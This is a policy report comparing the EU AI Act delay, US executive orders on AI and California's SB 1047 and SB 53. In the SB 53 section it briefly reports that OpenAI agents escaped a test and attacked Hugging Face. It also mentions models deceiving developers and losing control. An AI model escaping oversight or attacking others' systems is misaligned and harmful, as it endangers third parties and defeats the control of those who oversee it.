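The Commission had proposed tying the start date to its own decision that companies had adequate support, in the form of standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The rules would apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit six months after that decision, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices 12 months after it. Without that decision, the rules would still apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027 and to AI in products on 2 August 2028.

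This had some logic, because the duties would start when companies had the means to meet them. But a company might get only six months' notice of its deadline. The Commission would also have had wide discretion over when to give that notice, and both industry and campaigners would have lobbied it. In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry advised clients to keep preparing for the high-risk rules, since nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the Omnibus would pass.

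Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, which Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes to a shared concern about uncertainty. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the data-protection authorities had also questioned whether a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty.

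The legislators made the Commission's two latest possible dates the only dates, which removed any chance that the rules would apply earlier. That chance may have been small, because the rules for listed uses would have applied earlier only if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that support was ready.

### What the final text changed

The table compares the 2024 Act with the Commission's proposal and the published law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

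| Provision | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Final text, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027, or earlier if support is ready | From 2 December 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028, or earlier if support is ready | From 2 August 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
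| Watermarking by generative systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months | By 2 December 2026 | Delayed four months |
| AI literacy | Companies do their best to ensure sufficient literacy among staff | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies support literacy, with no guaranteed level | Weakened |
| Registration of exempted systems | Required, with a summary of reasons | Abolished | Required, without the summary | Weakened |
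| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act requirements apply directly | No change | Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law | Weakened; now a delegated duty |
| Content of the main duties for listed uses | Risk management, data quality, human oversight and others | Largely kept | Largely kept | Mostly unchanged |
| Main duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | Kept | Kept | Unchanged |
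| AI-made intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Strengthened |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Supervises systems built on a provider's own model | More systems; powers to be specified later | More systems; powers set out in the law | Strengthened |

Parliament and the Council restored much of what the Commission had wanted to remove. They kept registration and an AI literacy duty for companies, and they shortened the extra time for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it. They also restored a stricter privacy test, under which a company may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias only where this is "strictly necessary", rather than "necessary" as the Commission had proposed.

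Some of the restored duties are weaker than the originals. A company that exempts its own product from the high-risk rules must still register it and name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it sells the product. Regulators can request the full assessment, so the change mainly affects journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can see only the public entry.

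The legislators also loosened rules that the Commission had not proposed to change. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery such as a factory robot with an AI safety system. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time, the robot's maker may notice little difference, but if it is late, the maker will have to meet only the general machinery safety rules and not the AI-specific ones. It is odd to make another duty depend on rules the Commission has yet to write, since the amendment was prompted largely by late technical rules.

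Another change narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception should keep the most dangerous systems under the high-risk rules.

The law that postponed the high-risk rules also added two bans. A company may not sell an AI system meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council added a safety provision to a law meant to reduce burdens on business, and the Commission mentioned both in the title of its press release, *EU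 agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The bans took effect less than five months after the law was signed, and their start date did not depend on standards.

The AI Office became the only supervisor of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts. The Commission had wanted to specify the Office's powers later, in separate rules, but the legislators wrote most of them into the law. These include powers to inspect offices, demand access to AI systems, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply.

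The Office's funding is less certain. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process, much as an American authorisation leaves funding to a later appropriation.

### A delay with permanent effects

The postponement will exempt some products for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the original Act, a hiring tool for private employers had to be on sale before 2 August 2026 to qualify for this exemption. The postponement moved that date to 2 December 2027. A company that sells one unit before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements.

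Software changes often, so many companies will probably lose this exemption when they make a major update. Still, the rule gives them a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even where a redesign would make them safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The data-protection authorities objected to exempting existing systems in 2021 and again in 2026.

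### Whether late standards justified the delay

The case for postponement is strong for duties that need technical detail. A developer can test a hiring tool for bias without a standard, but it has to choose its own measures and guess what a regulator will accept. Careful companies could reach different answers, and authorities in different countries could disagree about them. A small firm might pay for an elaborate compliance system and then have to rebuild it when the standard appeared. If its country had not appointed a regulator, the firm couldn't ask one for advice.

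If the rules had applied from the original date, companies would have had no accepted standard to follow. The standards bodies approved the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission accepted it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

But the legislators also postponed duties that did not depend on technical standards. For example, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public services must assess how such a system could affect people's rights. The data-protection authorities had asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties. Parliament and the Council could have postponed only the requirements that depended on standards.

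The Commission could also have written common specifications itself, which Article 41 of the AI Act allows if the standards bodies miss their deadline. It extended the deadline instead. Writing the specifications would have been difficult, since the Commission lacked experts too, but it could have started with one or two areas.

Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind, and critics of the delay worry that these companies have less reason to hurry if late standards postpone their duties. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the emergency measures of October 2025 suggest that the standards bodies were trying to catch up. The incentive to delay still exists, and it also affects governments that were slow to appoint regulators.

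The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was also late, but the Commission refused to move the legal date and the Code came out in time. Its drafters had an easier job because they didn't need agreement among national standards bodies, but they were also working to a fixed deadline.

The new dates may also be postponed. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators told the Commission to have support for companies ready in time to "avoid further delays". The new dates are fixed, but so were those in the 2024 Act, and Colorado has postponed its own AI law more than once. Companies now have a precedent for requesting another postponement if the remaining standards are late.

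EN 18286 covers only quality management, one of the ten areas. It sets out how a company should organise its compliance work, according to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), but a company also needs standards on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity. The standards bodies aimed to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026, after which the Commission must review them.

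Faster drafting has also drawn complaints. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That month, civil-society groups also urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). More openness could slow the drafting further, but the standards will largely determine what the high-risk duties mean in practice, and most of the people those duties are meant to protect have no seat on the drafting committee.

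## Executive orders pairing AI safety with AI growth

A US president can end an executive order without a vote, whereas the EU needed votes in Parliament and the Council to postpone its high-risk rules. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. Some of the agencies' work under that order stopped, but some continued, occasionally under a new name.

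### What the 2023 order combined

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combines safety duties with goals on competition, talent and research. Biden wanted developers to report on their most powerful models and agencies to control the risks of the AI they used. He also wanted easier visas for AI specialists, help for small AI firms and a shared computing service for researchers.

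Most of the instructions went to federal agencies. Only two main categories of rules applied to AI and cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review all of those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

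### The reporting duty

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies about industries important to national defence. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of tests in which staff tried to make it do harm. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

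Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024, but it needed a regulation to make reporting routine. It took more than ten months to propose one. The September 2024 proposal would have required a company to report every quarter if it was training such a model or planned to within six months. The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Commerce never finished the rule.

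This duty had a basis in statute, but the Defense Production Act only allowed the president to demand the information and didn't require him to. When Trump revoked the order, the duty ended, although the president kept the power to demand the information.

A finished rule would have been harder to remove, but perhaps only slightly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department completed another Biden rule, which limited exports of AI chips and the most advanced models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

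### Safeguards for the government's own AI

Biden's order also required the White House budget office, OMB, to write rules for agencies that use AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

Trump gave OMB 60 days to rewrite the memorandum, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, ten days late, on 3 April 2025. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) describes the aim as making the guidance consistent with Trump's order. The White House (2025) blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for the slow spread of AI in government. Even so, much of the old memorandum is still recognisable in the new one.

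| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and governance boards | Required | Required | Kept |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year | Every year | Kept |
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI | Merged and renamed |
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Required | Required | Kept |
| Independent evaluation | A separate step | Part of the impact assessment | Kept in another form |
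| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Checks for unequal treatment of different groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers civil rights | Mostly dropped |
| Consulting the people affected | Required for rights-impacting AI | Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Telling people about a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | None | Dropped |
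| Human review or appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required, where appropriate | Kept |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | None | Dropped |
| Deadline for the minimum safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | Delayed 16 months |

Suppose an agency uses AI to flag benefit claims for fraud. Under either memorandum, it must test the tool, assess its effects, train the staff who use it and give rejected claimants a way to reach a human reviewer. Under M-24-10, it also had to check whether the tool flagged some racial groups more often than others and tell claimants when the AI had contributed to a decision against them. Dropping the notice also weakens the right to human review, which OMB kept, because claimants who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to appeal.

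M-24-10 already had a waiver process, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, although the National Law Review lists waivers for high-impact uses among the new memorandum's differences. The new memorandum more clearly loosens the rules by exempting small, temporary pilots, which agencies can run without all of the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them.

### Whether a statute helped

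Congress had already legislated on some of these safeguards. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years for a decade, and it requires agencies to publish plans for following that guidance. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses for five years. Both the plans and inventories survived the change of president.

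But the chief AI officers and governance boards also survived, although agencies had set them up only because Biden and OMB told them to. The discrimination checks largely disappeared, even though the 2020 Act required OMB's guidance to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias. The Act didn't say that agencies must follow those practices, and OMB can argue that the civil-rights part of the impact assessment is enough.

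The statutes therefore explain little of the pattern, and two other explanations fit better. First, Brookings traces some of the surviving safeguards, the inventories and the risk-based approach, to two orders from Trump's first term. Second, other safeguards were useful for the new goal of promoting AI. M-25-21, for example, gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI as well as restraining it. The discrimination checks had neither advantage, and the administration was removing similar language across the government, including from NIST's framework.

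### Research computing and finished documents

The research-computing service survived almost unchanged. Biden had given NSF 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing power, data and models that they couldn't otherwise afford. NSF launched it on time in January 2024 with help from other agencies and technology companies. Congress had ordered a study of such a resource in 2020 but not required the pilot. The Trump administration endorsed the project in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and two months later NSF invited bids for a centre to run it permanently.

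The pilot, like the chief AI officers, lasted without a statute because the new president also wanted it. It belonged to the growth half of Biden's order, so its survival is weak evidence about how safety provisions would fare.

Agencies had also finished many reports and guidelines by January 2025, and some are still useful. NIST still offers its supplement on generative AI, which companies can follow regardless of who is president. The Commerce Department's 2024 report on models with openly published weights had advised the government to monitor their risks rather than restrict the models, which suited the new administration.

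Guidance that imposed a continuing duty was more vulnerable to a change of president. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This addressed the fear that AI could help someone design a pathogen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and called for stricter enforcement. Officials missed the deadline, so the immediate effect was a gap in the policy, even though Trump wanted a stronger safety provision.

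### Federal land without the conditions

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for AI data centres. The Defense and Energy departments were each to find at least three sites, choose developers through a competition and lease them the land. Biden wanted the centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027. In return for the land, developers would have accepted conditions on safety, security, energy and labour.

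Trump left this order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318. The new order speeds up permits for data centres and, like the old one, offers federal land.

| Part of the bundle | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centres | Offered | Offered |
| Faster permits | Yes | Yes, with wider exemptions from environmental review |
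| Evaluation of AI models for national-security risks | Required of developers | No condition |
| Standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security | Required of developers | No general condition; military land is subject to the security needs of the base |
| Electricity | Developers bring enough new clean power to meet the centre's needs | No clean-power condition; support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power |
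| Labour standards | Required of developers | No condition |

The land programme continued without pause. In April 2025 the Energy Department had named 16 possible sites, with the same target of operating by the end of 2027. On 24 July, the day after Trump's order, it chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then began inviting proposals from developers.

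This is about as close to an experiment as the history of these orders offers, because two presidents wanted the same benefit for industry and only one wanted the conditions. Trump could easily keep the benefit and drop the conditions because they had different legal bases. Statute already allowed the two departments to lease their land, while the conditions rested only on Biden's order. No developer had signed a lease, so the conditions weren't in a contract either. Intel's were, and when Commerce loosened them, it kept the ones that statute required.

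The comparison is limited because Trump's objection to the clean-power condition was part of a wider dispute about energy, and he might have kept the security conditions if Biden had offered them alone. The Energy Department can still negotiate security terms in individual leases. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies to guard frontier (most advanced) models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The memorandum restored some of the security purpose, but as a task for agencies rather than a condition for developers leasing land.

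### The order of June 2026

By then Trump had also signed his own order on the dangers of advanced AI. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a promise not to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", then sets up a federal review of frontier models before release.

The review covers cyber risks only. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three steps for developers:

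1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

A developer can decline all of this, and Trump stated that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Most of the binding instructions are for agencies. Within 30 days they had to issue new directives on protecting federal computer systems and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

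The planned review of AI models became weaker before Trump signed the order. The May draft gave the government 90 days with a model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Some officials wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump approved the order once he thought enough of the industry accepted 30 days, according to a WIRED report carried in the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

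### A voluntary review in practice

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The NSA has a leading part in the testing and wants access to all AI models, but its deputy director wouldn't name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Without these details, nobody outside can judge whether the framework reduces any risk.

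The government's most forceful actions came before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but according to the Center for American Progress, in practice it ended all public access to the models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested the limit. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

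Critics on the left and right concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator at a right-leaning think tank called it a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress reached the same judgement in August. The White House had said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be overreach.

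The critics are right about the pressure, at least in OpenAI's case. But the export controls can't have punished Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, which did not exist yet, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The episode shows more clearly where the government's power came from. Just Security observed that Trump's order invokes no statute and so could not lawfully have imposed licensing. The export controls rest on a statute that Congress passed for other purposes. Biden had used the Defense Production Act in a similar way, but only to collect information, whereas under Trump the government delayed a product's release.

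It also did so without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so no one with outside expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But an extra reviewer would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

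*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits. These commitments are also voluntary. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes them as a sign that the government will continue to rely on self-regulation.

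### Why a safety provision came back

Trump had revoked Biden's order, and in December 2025 he had ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. He changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed federal officials. They could dismiss the danger as speculative until a leading developer held back its own product.

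The kind of danger also mattered, because cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and military networks are a national-security problem, and NIST's renamed safety institute had never stopped testing for such threats. Officials could present the new review as protecting America's lead, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) did so, listing cybersecurity and global leadership in AI in the same sentence. The order does not cover discrimination or people harmed by a faulty decision, the subjects OMB had cut back in 2025.

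The return was therefore partial, and the interruption did harm. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said that because the administration had dismissed the risks, it had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. He called the resulting approval system "almost vibes-based". Khan isn't a neutral judge, but the improvised decisions of June 2026 support his account. The reporting rule that Commerce never finished would have required developers of the largest models to send the government their safety-test results every quarter. Officials might then have learned what Mythos could do before Anthropic announced it.

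## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The federal review of advanced AI models is voluntary, but California has had a binding law since January 2026. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both combined safety duties with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presents CalCompute as "an industrial policy for AI".

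### The two bills compared

Both bills targeted frontier models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered such a model only if its training cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that a developer had adapted at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no cost test, but its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

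SB 53 also changed on its way through the legislature. The table shows the bill in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed amendments, and in its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written and in use before training starts | Published, with procedures "in specific detail" | Published, describing the developer's approach to ten topics |
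| Before release | Assess risks and add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish assessment results and the reasons for releasing a dangerous model | Publish summaries of the assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Committee proposed disclosing whether it can | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Committee proposed yearly audits from 2030 | None |
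| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Attorney General within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; fewer incidents count |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Amount left open | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
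| CalCompute | Plan for a cluster, if funded | Plan for a cluster, if funded | Plan for a cluster, if funded |

The two bills differ most in their rules for releasing a model. If a developer found that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have required it to reduce the risk to a reasonable level or withhold the model. SB 53 lets the developer release the model if its own plan allows this and it publishes a summary of what it found.

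The frontier AI framework required by SB 53 must cover topics such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft, but the legislature set no standard for any of them. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise little. A developer can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

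The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can be fined. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

### The veto and the working group

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that SB 1047 wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, when a smaller model used for a sensitive task could be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, so he may have had reasons that the message left out. His objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

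After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's final report, from June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Companies would decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they were doing, and others would check it.

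The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 as a bill on CalCompute and whistleblowers, with no requirements for safety plans or incident reports. Three weeks after the experts' report, Wiener added those requirements, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

### What Wiener gave up

Wiener had dropped most of SB 1047's binding limits before the July version, and more were cut over the summer. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Wiener later thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's staff also took part.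 It isn't clear who asked for which change.

The narrower definition of a reportable incident has mattered most so far. In July the bill covered any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and any loss of control that injured someone or cost them money or property. The final law covers these events only if they cause death or bodily injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, causes $1 billion in damage, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe of that scale materially more likely.

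A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Under the July text of SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if it cost Hugging Face money. SB 1047 would also have come closer to covering the attack, because it counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this clearly raised the risk of mass harm.

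The legislature also narrowed the kinds of cyberattack that count towards catastrophic risk. The July version of the bill included attacks that a person carried out with a model's help, but the final law includes only attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused.

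*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people protected. The final law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of the law, but SB 53 leaves so much to the companies' discretion that a serious danger may not involve one.

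Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. The July version would have made them publish these assessments, while the final law has them send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. That is a loss for the public, although a company may be more candid in private. One change made the law stricter by counting a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in July.

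### Whether CalCompute won votes

The Senate's 37–0 vote is weak evidence that CalCompute was popular. CalCompute was half of the bill at the time, but whistleblower protection was popular too, and the bill would have passed without the support of any one group. The harder test came later, when the bill included duties on companies and the industry was fighting them.

There is little sign that CalCompute helped then. Wiener's press release quotes eight supporters, including AI researchers, start-up founders and the head of a foundation. None of them names CalCompute, though the foundation head's statement that the bill "democratizes AI" may refer to it. Anthropic, the first large developer to endorse SB 53, did so because of the bill's transparency rules. Large AI companies don't need a public cluster, so CalCompute gave them little reason to accept the bill.

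SB 1047 included CalCompute, but Newsom still vetoed it. CalCompute was meant to appeal to people like Fei-Fei Li, who has long campaigned for public computing power for academics, but she publicly opposed the bill. Newsom later chose her to help lead his working group.

CalCompute may still have helped in ways that left no record. One of the bill's three official backers, Economic Security California Action, works on economic inequality and may have cared more about public computing than the two AI safety groups did. A legislator worried about seeming hostile to the industry could also point to CalCompute. Newsom did something similar in his signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which lists CalCompute under "Innovation" and doesn't mention that it still needed money. No one can know how the vote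 would have gone without CalCompute, but the smaller burden on companies and the backing of the governor's experts explain the bill's success better.

### A cluster without money

SB 53 sets no start date for companies' duties, so they took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's usual rule for new laws. The separate section on CalCompute "shall become operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". Like a federal authorisation, it provides no money itself. SB 1047 had a similar condition for CalCompute.

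The legislature hasn't provided any money for CalCompute since. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was missing from the budget after the state's May review. The California State Assembly's *In Print Budget Bills as of June 26, 2026* (2026) lists 177 changes that the final 2026–27 budget deal made. CalCompute isn't among them, though the transport department received $7.2 million to keep developing generative AI for safer roads. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, also says the legislature has appropriated no money for it.

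The sum needed was probably small, because SB 53 calls only for a consortium of 14 unpaid members to plan a cluster, not build one. The Secretary of Government Operations is supposed to appoint eight members and legislative leaders the other six. As the UC CalCompute Coalition points out, none of this can happen until the legislature provides money, so the official consortium does not exist.

A community group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency formed an unofficial CalCompute Consortium in 2026. Its leader, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to publish a report by 1 January 2027, the date the official framework is due.

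That report may be useful, but it would not by itself meet the requirement in SB 53. The group is mapping who has computing power in California, who lacks it and which training programmes could use it. This covers two or three of the seven subjects in the law. The official report must also estimate what CalCompute would cost, suggest where its funding could come from and recommend how to govern it. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives the January deadline and shows no filing. Strictly, the agency won't be in breach if it files nothing, because the deadline is in the same section that never became operative.

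In California, SB 53's safety duties took effect while CalCompute, the industrial part of the bundle, stalled. The Trump administration did the opposite with Biden's order on data centres, keeping the federal land and dropping the conditions. Funding seems to explain the difference. Companies bear most of the cost of SB 53's safety duties, so those duties could begin without a budget. The federal land programme didn't need new money from Congress either. CalCompute did need public money, and after the bill became law its supporters had nothing left to offer in exchange for that funding.

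### The first year of the company duties

SB 53 is in force, but it is harder to show that it has changed what companies do. Its most visible result is the safety frameworks companies have published. Anthropic, for example, released one written for SB 53 in December 2025, though it had voluntarily published a safety policy since 2023. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such documents, but said that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently.

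Outsiders can use the frameworks to check what developers do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The Attorney General can now seek a fine if the allegation is right, whereas a year earlier the framework would have been a voluntary promise.

Incident reports are confidential, and the state has not published a count. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, without naming companies. A low count would be hard to interpret because the law's definition excludes most incidents short of death or disaster. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, calls for California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters, such as how much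 detail a framework should contain, as choices the state has yet to make. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, co-wrote the report, so at least one person close to the law's design thinks it needs work.

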